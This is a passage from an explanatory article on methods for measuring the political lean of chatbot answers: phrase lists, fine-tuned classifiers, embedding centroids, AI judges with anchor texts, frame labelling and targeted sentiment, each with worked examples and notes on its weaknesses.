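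An easier option is to score a large sample of ordinary English on the same topics and subtract the result from the chatbot's score. Choosing the sample is difficult because, as Rozado notes, there is no agreed standard for everyday language. Newspapers, Wikipedia and Reddit would each produce a different score. Researchers could also count only pairs of phrases that name the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". This would stop "health insurance" from counting as Democratic merely because people often need to mention it. Researchers would still have to check which term in each pair is more common in ordinary writing.

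A left lean is still the most likely interpretation for the 2024 chat models, because the policy labels and sentiment scores also indicate one and don't depend on word frequency. The phrase count is weaker evidence of a left lean than its uniform result suggests, and it doesn't reliably estimate the size of the lean.

### Phrases that come from the prompts

Some of the partisan phrases in the answers probably came from the prompts. "Voting rights" was one of the 27 topics and also one of the most Democratic phrases. If each of a model's 30 answers on the subject used the term five times, that would add 150 Democratic phrases to its count. Other prompts could have added Republican phrases, since Rozado's topics also included states' rights and Second Amendment rights, which conservatives tend to emphasise.

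Names can have the same effect. A factual account of Barack Obama's presidency will almost certainly mention the Affordable Care Act, and so include the Democratic phrase "affordable care". Most of the texts were about people, so the choice of the 290 figures may have affected the score more than the choice of policy topics did.

This could also help explain two other results. Base models follow instructions poorly, so they would repeat fewer phrases from the prompt and score closer to zero. RightwingGPT received the same prompts as the other models, so it too would have had to write about voting rights and Obama. If the prompts favoured Democratic phrases overall, they would have pulled its score to the left.

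Research on Reddit shows a similar problem. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, built a phrase list from the 2021 Congressional Record and applied it to 6.9 million posts and comments from before and after ChatGPT's release. Comments probably written with AI help moved towards the politics of the post they answered. The team attributes this to the models' tendency to agree with users, but a reply that only repeated the post's vocabulary would also score closer to it. Agreement is probably part of the explanation, since Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terms in a prompt can change a model's position as well as its wording.

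Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring each answer without the phrases that appear in its prompt. They can also score the policy texts and the texts about people separately, or leave out one topic at a time to see whether the result changes. They can do all of this without generating new answers, because Rozado published the prompts and all the models' responses.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all the leading chat models in the study, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on models from 2026. Rozado's follow-up posts in early 2025 relied mainly on political tests instead. *LLMs are left-leaning models* (Hein, 2025) summarises one set of results, in which Grok 3 was closer to the centre than models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranking closest on three of four tests.

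The closest thing to a repetition of this test is *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI agents' posts with their owners' tweets. It covered 10,659 agents that posted on Moltbook, a social network for agents, during the network's first week. The comparison used 43 features, one of which was a score based on partisan phrases. Overall, the agents resembled their owners, even when the owners had not written a public description for them. The study therefore shows how an owner can influence an agent's writing, but it doesn't score the political lean of the underlying models.

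Other tests suggest that the left lean has persisted in many models, but that the ranking has changed. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 *Washington Post* test that classified the arguments in chatbots' answers. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Google's Gemini models had been the most biased in Rozado's ranking, so either they changed or the two methods measure different things. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the *Washington Post*'s method doesn't support the claim of a large left-wing bias.

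Results about politics can go out of date within one generation of models. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeated an experiment in which AI agents analysed immigration data while playing someone for or against immigration. The role had affected the findings with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the effect disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Although playing a role is different from writing with a default lean, the change is a good reason not to assume that scores from 2024 still apply.

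A new test would also need a more recent phrase list, but the Congressional Record now contains a good deal of AI-written text. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Record from 2023 onwards through an AI detector, which classified 25% of documents from the latest three months as AI-generated. The share was 26% in the written material that members add to the Record and about 3% in floor speeches. Claude rated the AI-written text as more socially progressive than other text from the same party, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Decker suspects that this difference reflects the models' writing style rather than a change in members' views. Using only floor speeches for the new list would exclude most of the AI-written text, so the test would be less likely to compare chatbots with their own writing.

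## Classifiers and embeddings trained on partisan text

Phrase counts can't distinguish a text that uses a partisan phrase from one that quotes it to object to it. This is a particular problem with chatbots, which often report what each side says. Programs that delete very common words also often delete "not", so "Congress should repeal the death tax" and "Congress should not repeal the death tax" can become the same text.

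Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by training classifiers on partisan text, comparing embeddings, and asking another language model to judge the text.

### How a classifier scores a text

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. In the simplest kind, every feature of a text has a weight, which is positive if the feature points to Republicans and negative if it points to Democrats. The program adds up the weights and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

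*P*(Republican) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Suppose "death tax" has a weight of 1.2 and "minimum wage" a weight of −0.8. A text that uses each phrase once has a total weight of 0.4, which gives a 60% probability that its author is a Republican, compared with 50% for a total of zero.

Training sets the weights. The program starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the party behind a labelled text and calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct party. If the author is a Republican, a 60% probability of Republican gives a loss of 0.51, and a 90% probability gives 0.11. The program then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over thousands of texts.

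A classifier based on phrase counts can't distinguish using a phrase from quoting it. Newer classifiers start from a language model such as RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that was trained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. RoBERTa represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, so "death tax" after "the so-called" gets different numbers from "death tax" in a slogan. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training the whole network on partisan text to predict which party the text came from. The network learns to use context only where this helps predict the party, so it can still get an individual negation wrong.

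The classifier's probability measures its confidence in the label, not how extreme the text is. It may assign 95% to a mild article that contains one telltale name and 60% to a radical article written in unusual language.

### News articles that politicians share

In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) trained a classifier on news that politicians had shared on Twitter. They applied it to nine million newspaper articles to find out how much of a newspaper's slant comes from its journalists. The same classifier could also be applied to a chatbot's answers.

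1. They collected 4.4 million tweets from about 1,800 politicians' accounts, which linked to more than a million different pages. They tried to download a random 600,000 of these.
2. They dropped pages that were not news, were not in English, were very short or had no named author. Language models stripped out menus, captions and advertisements.
3. They labelled each article with the party of the politician who had tweeted it. Politicians sometimes share an article to attack it, so GPT-5-mini read each tweet together with the article. It found that about 3% of the tweets criticised the article, and the team removed those.
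4. This left 182,538 labelled articles, 128,105 from Democrats and 54,433 from Republicans. An article appears once for each time a politician shared it, so the number of different articles is about 108,000.
5. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, after removing any test article whose text also appeared in the training data.

They also weighted the articles so that the two parties counted equally in every month. In a month with 700 Democratic and 300 Republican articles, each Democratic article would get a weight of 0.71 and each Republican article a weight of 1.67. Without weights, the classifier could do well by favouring "Democrat" for ambiguous articles.

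For the same reason, plain accuracy would be misleading. A program that labeled every article Democratic would be right about 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of Democratic articles classified correctly and the percentage of Republican articles classified correctly, so that program would score 50%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 82%. Its area under the curve was 0.90, which means that when one article is picked at random from each party, the classifier gives the Republican one the higher score 90% of the time. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the team used the same test articles to decide which version of the classifier to keep.

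This corpus resembles chatbot output more closely than the Congressional Record does. Politicians supply the labels, but the text is by journalists, who write in full explanatory paragraphs for general readers. An article about the estate tax contains no procedural phrases such as "I yield the floor" and few slogans outside quotations. However, the label is a less direct measure of the text's political lean. It shows which party's politicians wanted people to read an article, and they may have wanted that because of its subject, its facts or a flattering mention of themselves.

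### Agreement with human readers

Boxell and colleagues checked their scores against an older dataset in which people rated how favourable news articles from 2013 were to each party. They used ratings from readers who did not know which outlet published the article. For comparison, they trained two simpler classifiers on articles that politicians tweeted. One was FastText, which largely ignores word order, and the other was a phrase-based method following Gentzkow and colleagues.

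| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.29 | 8.4% |
| FastText | 0.19 | 3.5% |
| Phrase-based classifier | 0.12 | 1.3% |

When the team used all three scores together to predict the ratings, the phrase score added almost nothing. This is good evidence that context matters, since the phrase method and RoBERTa were trained on the same articles.

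The correlation of 0.29 is low, but agreement between the human readers was also low. One reader's ratings explained only 15.1% of the variation in another's, equivalent to a correlation of 0.39, although the second reader had also seen the outlet's name. The classifier therefore comes fairly close to a human reader on a single article, but neither is reliable.

Long answers are also a problem because the classifier processes only the first 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. If a chatbot's essay argues for repealing the estate tax and presents the objections at the end, the score may not reflect the objections. Researchers can split long answers into parts and average the scores.

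### Did the classifier learn the outlet?

Republican politicians share a lot of Fox News content and Democratic politicians share other outlets, so a classifier could do well by recognising an outlet's house style. It would then be of little use for measuring the lean of text from other sources.

Boxell and colleagues tested whether the classifier had only learned to recognise outlets by dividing the same articles in two ways. In the first, they assigned articles to the training and test sets at random, so most outlets appeared in both. In the second, they assigned whole outlets, so no outlet appeared in both. A classifier that only recognised outlets would do much worse in the second test.

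Balanced accuracy averaged 83.1% when the test articles were chosen at random and 76.9% when they came from outlets absent from the training data. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier's advantage over guessing was about four fifths as large on the new outlets. Each average came from only five random splits, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.139). It could also have arisen because the test sets contained different mixes of articles.

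A chatbot is an unfamiliar outlet to the classifier, so 76.9% is the better guide to how well the classifier might do on a chatbot's answers. Even that may be too high, because chatbots differ in style from newspapers more than newspapers differ from one another.

Some evidence also suggests that the classifier detects an author's politics within a single outlet. In both the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it scored opinion pieces by the 2016 Republican presidential candidates as more conservative than those by the Democratic candidates.

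### The words behind the scores

A fine-tuned classifier has over a hundred million weights, and nobody can read the reasons for a score directly from them. Boxell and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features, to estimate how much each token contributed to the scores. Some results make political sense, with "climate", "inequality" and "voting" pushing scores towards the Democrats and "tax", "business" and "government" pushing them towards the Republicans. Others look accidental, such as "Detroit" on the Democratic side and "said", "year" and "percent" on the Republican side.

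Politicians' names are the biggest worry for anyone scoring chatbots. "Trump" was among the strongest Democratic tokens and "Obama" among the strongest Republican ones, presumably because politicians like to share bad news about their opponents. A neutral biography of Donald Trump could therefore get a Democratic score just because it uses his name.

The team tried removing such clues from the training articles:

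| Training text | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 0.31 |
| Without state and local place names | 78.6% | 0.28 |
| Also without people, organisations and dates | 74.7% | 0.22 |

(The correlation in the first row differs slightly from the earlier one because it compares ranks.)

Accuracy and agreement with human readers both fell, which suggests that the names carried real information about slant, so Boxell and colleagues kept the original version for their newspapers. For chatbots, the stricter versions are probably worth running too, because the user usually chooses whom an answer is about. If a model's lean disappears when the names are removed, the prompts may have caused it.

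A similar question is how much of the slant comes from topic, since the score deliberately includes the choice of subject. When the team sorted newspaper articles into 17 topics, differences between topics accounted for only 9.2% of the variation in slant. But the topics are as broad as "politics and government", so much of the remaining variation could come from which story an article covers.

### Embeddings and centroids

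Another way to use a labelled corpus is to measure which party's text an answer most resembles, with no training on party labels at all. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average of all the embeddings from one party is that party's centroid. Closeness is usually cosine similarity:

sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

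It is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, used centroids to test how well language models write speeches for British parties. Their reference corpus has 447,778 speeches from the British part of ParlaMint, for 2015 to 2022. They grouped the speeches by the orientation of the speaker's party, on a scale from −6 for far left to +6 for far right, and calculated a centroid for each group. Their Political Spectrum Alignment score first finds the centroid nearest to a generated speech *s*, then reduces the similarity if that centroid belongs to the wrong part of the spectrum:

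PSA = sim(*s*, *c*\*) × max(0, 1 − |φₑ − φ\*| / 12)

Here *c*\* is the nearest centroid, φ\* is its position on the scale, and φₑ is the position of the party specified in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for a Labour speech, and that centre-left parties are at −2 and centre-right ones at +2.

1. The speech has a similarity of 0.62 to the centre-left centroid and 0.66 to the centre-right one. All the others are lower.
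2. The nearest centroid is the centre-right one, 4 points from where the speech should be.
3. The score is 0.66 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.44.

If the similarity to the centre-left centroid had been 0.67 instead of 0.62, it would have been the nearest centroid and the score would have been 0.67. A tiny change in wording can move the score by half. The score also mixes politics with style. A blog post that matches Labour's politics perfectly might have a similarity of only 0.3 to any parliamentary speech, and so score 0.3.

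Political Spectrum Alignment measures whether a model follows an instruction to sound like a party, which is not the same as its own lean. To measure lean, researchers can leave the party out of the prompt and subtract one similarity from the other:

lean = sim(*s*, right centroid) − sim(*s*, left centroid)

This also cancels some of the effect of style, since a blog post is about equally unlike both parties' speeches.

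### How topic can decide the result

Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, and subtracting similarities doesn't fix that. In a hypothetical embedding with only two numbers, the first is positive for texts about defence and negative for texts about health, and the second is positive for conservative texts and negative for left-wing ones. Conservatives talk more about defence, so their centroid is (0.6, 0.2), while Labour's is (−0.6, −0.2). A left-wing speech on defence, at (0.9, −0.3), has a similarity of 0.8 to the Conservative centroid and −0.8 to Labour's. The method classifies it as Conservative because the topic outweighs the position. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

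The British corpus contains likely examples. The only party it classes simply as "right" is Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party, with 15 speakers, so a chatbot's answer about the Irish border might be close to the "right" centroid whatever its political lean. The "left" centroid is based on three Green Party speakers, so an answer about recycling could be close to that one. The Conservatives were also in government throughout the period, so their centroid partly reflects how ministers talk.

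Koniaris and colleagues support their score by showing that it differed significantly between political orientations and that fine-tuning on real speeches raised it in all five models they tested. But fine-tuning also teaches a model parliamentary style and each party's favourite subjects, either of which would raise the score without any change in ideology. The researchers did not compare the scores with human judgements.

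A partial remedy is to calculate a separate centroid for each topic, so that an answer about taxation is compared only with speeches about taxation. The corpus has the necessary topic labels. The method would work for Labour and the Conservatives, but the Greens have only 1,992 speeches, so most topics would have very few.

### AI judges and anchor texts

In the third approach, which needs no labelled corpus, researchers ask a language model to place a text on a political scale, as several of the studies described earlier did. The model can follow negation and quotation, and can explain its score. But if the prompt only asks how left-wing a text is, the model may apply a different standard for "somewhat left-wing" to each topic.

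Anchor texts give the scale fixed ends. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, wrote prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by one of about 500 political topics. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced two anchors. Its instructions were to act as a secret left-wing activist for one and a secret right-wing activist for the other, while appearing neutral and making no false claims. The judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared an answer with both anchors:

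| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | About as left-wing as the left anchor |
| 2 | Left-wing, but milder than the left anchor |
| 3 | Balanced between the anchors |
| 4 | Right-wing, but milder than the right anchor |
| 5 | About as right-wing as the right anchor |

The judge also rated the answer's substance from 0 to 2, because an answer with almost no content would otherwise count as perfectly balanced.

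Phan and colleagues used these scores to train Qwen3-14B, rewarding answers that scored near 3. To measure the outcome separately, they had GPT-5.5 compare pairs of answers about matching subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and rate on a three-point scale how differently Qwen3-14B had treated them. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, where 100% means equal treatment. This suggests that the anchor scores contained useful information, since the improvement appeared in a different test with a different judge. But the training also rewarded helpful answers to requests from both sides, so the improvement can't be attributed to the anchor scores alone.

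The main weakness is that the anchors define the middle. Suppose that on a true scale from −10 to +10, the left anchor is at −8 and the right anchor only at +4. The midpoint is −2, so the judge will rate a mildly left-wing answer as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they audited the anchors that four models wrote. An AI judge rated the left and right texts as clearly different for at least 97% of topics when Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or Gemini wrote them, but for only 45% when GPT-5.5 did. The audit checked whether the two anchors differed and leaned in the intended directions, but not whether they were equally far from the centre.

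Bang and colleagues also had models write their anchors. The anchors could instead come from a reference corpus, for example one Democratic and one Republican speech on the same bill. Real politicians would then define the ends of the scale, although differences in style between the speeches and the chatbot's answers might affect the judge's assessment.

The choice of judge also matters, partly because a judge may have a political lean of its own. Phan and colleagues repeated their paired test with four judges and report that the ranking of models held up. Their own trained model came first each time, but the order of some other models changed. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and Grok 4.3 scored 25.2%. With Gemini as the judge, GPT-5.5 fell to 26.8% and Grok rose to 29.8%.

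Few studies check their model judges against human annotators, and the checks tend to be small. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had models respond to posts by politicians from 23 countries, then used Gemma 3 27B to label each response as supporting the post, opposing it, neutral or uncertain. Human annotators accepted the label for 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments written to accompany a shared post. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate for the comments could be from 64% to 90%. The annotators could also see Gemma's label while they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

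### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | Data needed | Can people read the reasons for a score? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Thousands of labelled texts, preferably similar to the chatbot's answers | Only roughly, from lists of influential words | Recognises outlets, names or places |
| Centroids | Labelled texts from each party, but no training on the labels | Hardly, though researchers can look up the most similar speeches | Matches topic or style instead of position |
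| AI judge | No labelled corpus, but ideally two anchors per topic | Yes, but the judge's explanation may not be what produced the score | Scale shifts with the judge and the anchors |

Tam provides a rare comparison of methods on the same material, tweets by members of Congress. Llama 3.1 8B named the right party for 64.4% of the tweets when asked directly, which is close to using it as a judge. Tam also recorded the 4,096 numbers that represent each tweet at one of the model's middle layers. A centroid method, which scored the tweets along the line between the average Democratic tweet and the average Republican one, gave an area under the curve of 0.715. A classifier trained on the same numbers reached 0.945, or 0.935 by a more conservative estimate.

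The 64.4% is an accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, and a larger model would probably be a better judge. But the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 is large. Both methods used the same numbers, but only the classifier could learn which ones mattered for party and ignore the rest. Some of the classifier's advantage may come from recognising individual politicians by their habits. Dividing the tweets by author, as Boxell and colleagues divided articles by outlet, would show how much.

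## Separating content, framing and tone

Most classifiers and AI judges reduce a text to one score, which doesn't show where the lean comes from. Two answers can take the same position and still lean in different ways. Suppose a user asks two chatbots whether farm workers who are in the United States illegally should be allowed to stay.

Answer A: "Congress should let illegal immigrants who work on farms stay. Growers lose crops for lack of pickers, and legal workers would pay more tax. Opponents fear that this would encourage more illegal crossings."

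Answer B: "Congress should let undocumented farm workers stay. They have picked our food for decades, and it is unjust that they live in fear of deportation. Opponents are whipping up hatred to win votes."

| Layer | What to score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Stance, from −2 (against) to +2 (for) | +2 | +2 |
| Content | Facts raised | Crop losses, tax, illegal crossings | Decades of work, deportation |
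| Framing | Main aspect stressed | Economy | Fairness |
| Framing | Term for the workers | "Illegal immigrants" | "Undocumented" |
| Tone | Feeling towards opponents, from −1 to +1 | 0 | −1 |

A phrase count would probably place A to the right of B, because "illegal immigrants" is among the Republican phrases that Wang and colleagues took from the 2021 Congressional Record. A measure of tone would show a lean only in B.

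### Topic choice and wording

In *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media*, Demszky, Garg and colleagues (2019) separated topic choice from wording in 4.4 million tweets about 21 US mass shootings. They labelled users as Democrats or Republicans by which party's politicians each user mostly followed. They measured partisanship with the leave-out estimator described earlier, in which 0.5 means that a word or phrase gives no information about its author's party.

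1. They converted the tweets into embeddings and grouped similar ones into eight topics, such as news, laws and policy, and solidarity with the victims. They dropped tweets that fell between two topics, about 22% of the total.
2. To measure topic choice, they replaced each tweet with the name of its topic and calculated how well the topic alone revealed the author's party.
3. To measure wording, they calculated partisanship separately within each topic and averaged the results, giving more weight to topics with more tweets.

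Suppose Democrats devote 60% of their tweets to laws and 40% to news, and Republicans do the reverse. Someone who knows only a tweet's topic will, on average, assign a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 to its author's true party. Now suppose that in tweets about laws, Democrats choose "gun control" over "gun rights" 80% of the time and Republicans 20% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.68, so the wording is a much better guide to party than the topic.

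The real data showed the same pattern for most of the shootings, though the differences were smaller. Republicans wrote more about the investigation and the shooter's identity, and Democrats wrote more about laws and solidarity. But wording within a topic was more partisan than the choice of topic. Wording was most partisan in tweets about the shooter's identity and ideology, at 0.55, and least in news, at 0.51. These figures look small because each measures what a single word or phrase reveals, and a tweet contains several.

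In the tweets about shootings, Democrats always used the word "terrorist" more than Republicans when the shooter was white, and Republicans always used it more when the shooter was a person of colour. A phrase list built from all the tweets combined might therefore treat the word as neutral. The setting may have mattered as well as race, because white gunmen carried out nearly all the shootings in schools and places of worship.

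The broader the topics, the more of the difference between parties counts as wording. If one party writes mostly about background checks and the other mostly about arming teachers, this method will count that as a difference in wording, because both fall under "laws and policy". With eighty topics instead of eight, some of it would count as a difference in topic.

Measuring a chatbot's choice of topics requires different prompts from measuring its wording. To measure topic choice, researchers can ask an open question, such as what Congress should do after a shooting, and count how often the answers mention gun laws, mental health or school security. To measure wording, they can name a narrow topic in the prompt and compare the answers only with what legislators said about that topic.

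### Denotation and connotation

A term's denotation is what it refers to. Its connotation is whatever else it suggests, including the likely politics of the person using it. "Estate tax" and "death tax" have the same denotation but different connotations. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, point out that ordinary embeddings mix denotation and connotation, so two phrases can be close together either because they concern the same policy or because the same party uses them.

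"Are 'Undocumented Workers' the Same as 'Illegal Aliens ..." describes a neural network that splits each word's embedding into one for denotation and another for connotation. The network was trained on text from the Congressional Record for 1981 to 2011, with the bill under debate as the label for denotation and the speaker's party as the label for connotation.

1. One classifier tries to predict the bill from the denotation embedding, and another tries to predict the party from it.
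2. Training changes the denotation embedding so that the first classifier does well and the second can only guess.
3. The connotation embedding gets the reverse treatment, so that it reveals the party but not the bill.
4. A further part of the network tries to rebuild the original embedding from the two new ones. Training rewards success here too, which discourages the network from throwing away the rest of a word's meaning.

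If the split works, two names for the same thing should move closer together in denotation and further apart in connotation. The table shows the cosine similarity of three pairs:

| Pair | Original | Denotation | Connotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate tax / death tax | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Public option / government-run | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Undocumented workers / illegal aliens | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

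The method worked for the first two pairs but hardly separated the third. A version trained on about 15 times as many sentences, without the bill labels, did push "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" far apart in connotation. But only 5 of its 13 pairs moved closer together in denotation.

In a test with a search engine, removing partisan information from the embeddings also removed a lot of useful meaning. With ordinary embeddings trained on partisan news, 57% of the top results for right-leaning searches came from right-leaning outlets, while with the denotation embeddings the results were almost evenly balanced. But in a sample of ten searches, the share of relevant results among the top ten fell from 78% to 37%. This version used no labels for denotation, and Webson and colleagues expect that adding them would help.

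In principle, the denotation embeddings could find congressional speeches that discuss the same thing as a chatbot's answer, and the connotation embeddings could then show whose wording the answer resembles. The result would depend less on topic than it does with party centroids. But the method gives each term one fixed embedding wherever it appears, so it has the same problem with quotations as a phrase count.

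### Frames and how to label them

The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them "more salient in a communicating text". Framing encourages readers to see a problem, its cause and its remedy in a particular way. Answer A frames the farm workers' situation as a labour shortage and answer B as an injustice.

To compare frames across subjects, researchers need a list that isn't tied to one issue. Amber Boydstun and colleagues drew up one in 2014, with 15 dimensions. The examples here apply them to immigration:

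| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Economic | Effects on wages and taxes |
| Capacity and resources | Whether there are enough immigration judges |
| Morality | A duty to help strangers |
| Fairness and equality | Whether the rules treat people alike |
| Legality and constitutionality | What the courts allow |
| Policy prescription and evaluation | Whether a visa scheme works |
| Crime and punishment | Penalties for smugglers |
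| Security and defence | Control of the border |
| Health and safety | Deaths in the desert |
| Quality of life | Families living apart |
| Cultural identity | Language and national traditions |
| Public opinion | What polls show |
| Political | Which party gains votes |
| External regulation and reputation | Treaties and relations with Mexico |
| Other | Anything else |

People can label frames by hand, following written instructions, but this is slow. Keyword matching is faster but crude. A program that looks for "cost" will find an economic frame in "it cost them their lives". A language model can label frames with more attention to context, but its labels need checking against human ones. Researchers should use the same method for the chatbot's answers and the parties' texts, so that at least some of its mistakes affect both alike.

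Researchers can then compare a model's mix of frames with each party's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence in the same way as for phrases. Here is an invented example with four frames:

| Frame | Democrats | Republicans | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and equality | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Economic | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Security and defence | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Legality and constitutionality | 20% | 20% | 20% |

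The model's framing looks Democratic because its divergence is 0.04 bits from the Democrats and 0.17 bits from the Republicans. It scores closer to the Democrats mainly because it seldom mentions security. The table also shows that the model stresses fairness only half as much as the Democrats do and writes about the economy more than either party.

A frame also doesn't determine a stance. An economic frame can be used to support immigration, because immigrants pay taxes, or to oppose it, because they may compete for jobs. Counting frames separately for supportive and critical texts keeps these opposing uses from being added together.

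### Headlines from eleven models

Bang and colleagues measured stance, frames and tone in the same set of headlines. The models they tested, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are now out of date, so the findings are mostly of historical interest, but the method would work with newer models.

1. Each of the eleven models wrote 1,000 headlines on each of 14 topics. Ten were issues, such as gun control and the death penalty, and four were events or disputes, such as the Hong Kong protests.
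2. For each of the ten issues, the same model also wrote headlines for one side and headlines for the other. These were the anchors.
3. A program converted all the headlines into embeddings. For each ordinary headline, it then found the most similar anchor on each side.

The distance from the supporting side is the average of these similarities with a minus sign, so that a greater similarity means a smaller distance:

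*d*(pro) = −(1/*n*) Σ sim(*y*ₖ, nearest supporting anchor to *y*ₖ)

Here *n* is the number of ordinary headlines and *y*ₖ is one of them. The distance from the opposing side, *d*(opp), works the same way. The strength of the model's stance is the gap between the two:

strength = |*d*(pro) − *d*(opp)|

If a model's headlines about gun control have an average similarity of 0.80 to the nearest supporting anchors and 0.65 to the nearest opposing ones, the distances are −0.80 and −0.65. The difference is 0.15, so the model is scored as supporting gun control with a strength of 15%. When the difference was not statistically significant, the team labelled the model neutral.

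Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and issue were neutral. The models generally favoured gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform. They split on reproductive rights, with five in favour, five against and one neutral. Models from the same developer could also differ a lot. The larger of two Llama 2 models supported same-sex marriage with a strength of 23%, compared with 3.3% for the smaller one.

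To study framing, the team counted Boydstun's dimensions and the people, places and organisations that each model mentioned. On same-sex marriage, the four models they compared used broadly similar mixes of frames, differing most in their use of fairness and equality. The smaller Llama 2 model mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model. Models that opposed the death penalty often brought up Pope Francis, who had called for its abolition. Most models wrote disproportionately about the United States, even though the topics weren't specifically American. Jais, a model trained on Arabic and English, often wrote about the United Arab Emirates instead.

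Some of what the method counts as stance may be a choice of which facts to report. The larger Llama 2 model referred to the legalisation of same-sex marriage in 32% of its headlines on the subject, compared with 15% for the smaller one. "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" is a plain report of the law, but it resembles a supporting anchor such as "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry". The larger model could therefore score higher just by reporting the change in the law more often.

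A bigger problem is that each model wrote its own anchors. The method assumes that the supporting and opposing anchors are equally extreme, which Bang and colleagues acknowledge may be false. They wanted the anchors to reflect each model's knowledge of a topic, but using different anchors for each model also gives each one a different scale, so the 23% and the 3.3% aren't strictly comparable. A model that writes mild anchors for both sides will get a low score even if its ordinary headlines are one-sided, because its two sets of anchors are so alike.

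Anchors from real politicians, such as the headlines of their press releases, would put all the models on one scale. They would also contain the arguments that each side makes. A model asked to oppose same-sex marriage may write about "traditional family values" when real opponents are talking about religious freedom. On an issue that divides both parties internally, the two parties' anchors would overlap, so even a model with a strong opinion would rightly score near zero for partisan lean. However, press releases are full of politicians' names and boasts, which researchers would have to remove before the comparison.

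### Tone towards a named target

The overall mood of a text is a poor guide to its politics, since any account of a famine will be gloomy whatever the writer's politics. Targeted sentiment is the feeling that a text expresses towards a particular person, group or policy. "The senator bravely exposed the agency's failures" is positive about the senator and negative about the agency, so an average for the whole sentence would hide both. Bang and colleagues used a program that scores each target separately, and found that three of the models that supported same-sex marriage wrote negatively about bans on it. Rozado's finding that chat models wrote more warmly about figures on the left also concerns targeted sentiment.

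Blame and inflammatory language are worth measuring separately. Blame means holding somebody responsible for a bad outcome, which a text can do politely: "Unemployment rose because the governor ended the scheme." Inflammatory language insults, mocks or is meant to enrage, and can do so without blaming anyone for anything specific. In the tweets about mass shootings, Demszky and colleagues used "should have" as a rough sign of blame and found it more often in Democrats' tweets. Republicans used more words associated with fear, and Democrats more words associated with sadness, while anger was about equal. Combining all of these into one measure of negative tone would have hidden most of the difference.

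Tone is difficult to measure without also measuring content. In *Politifact Language Audit* (2018), Card, Lin and Smith looked for signs that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, wrote differently about the two parties. They removed all quotations from about 10,000 articles and trained a classifier to guess whether each article was about a Democrat or a Republican. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing Republican. But most of the words it relied on were names, party labels and PolitiFact's verdicts, such as "false", which the site gave to Republicans more often.

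Accuracy fell to 65% without those words and others that could reveal the party. Among the remaining clues, "however" and "actually" pointed to Republicans and "source" and "statistics" to Democrats, which could suggest a difference in tone. But an article that finds a claim false will naturally contain more words like "however". Card and colleagues concluded that this part of the analysis showed no obvious sign of bias.

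The same test would work on a chatbot's texts about politicians, where names and offices would be equally strong clues. Matching the politicians as well would be more informative, for example by comparing what the chatbot writes about a Democratic and a Republican senator accused of the same offence. A difference in warmth would then be harder to explain by what the senators had done.

### Eight features of television news

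*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* breaks a lean score into parts. The study covers 408,464 news programmes on six American television stations from January 2013 to March 2025, split into segments of about 800 words. GPT-4o scored a sample of segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and gave a short reason for each score. The researchers identified eight recurring features in these reasons and had GPT-4o mark each one as present or absent. They trained smaller neural networks on the results to label the remaining segments.

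They then fitted a linear equation that predicts a segment's score from its features. It starts at 50.4 and adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each feature present:

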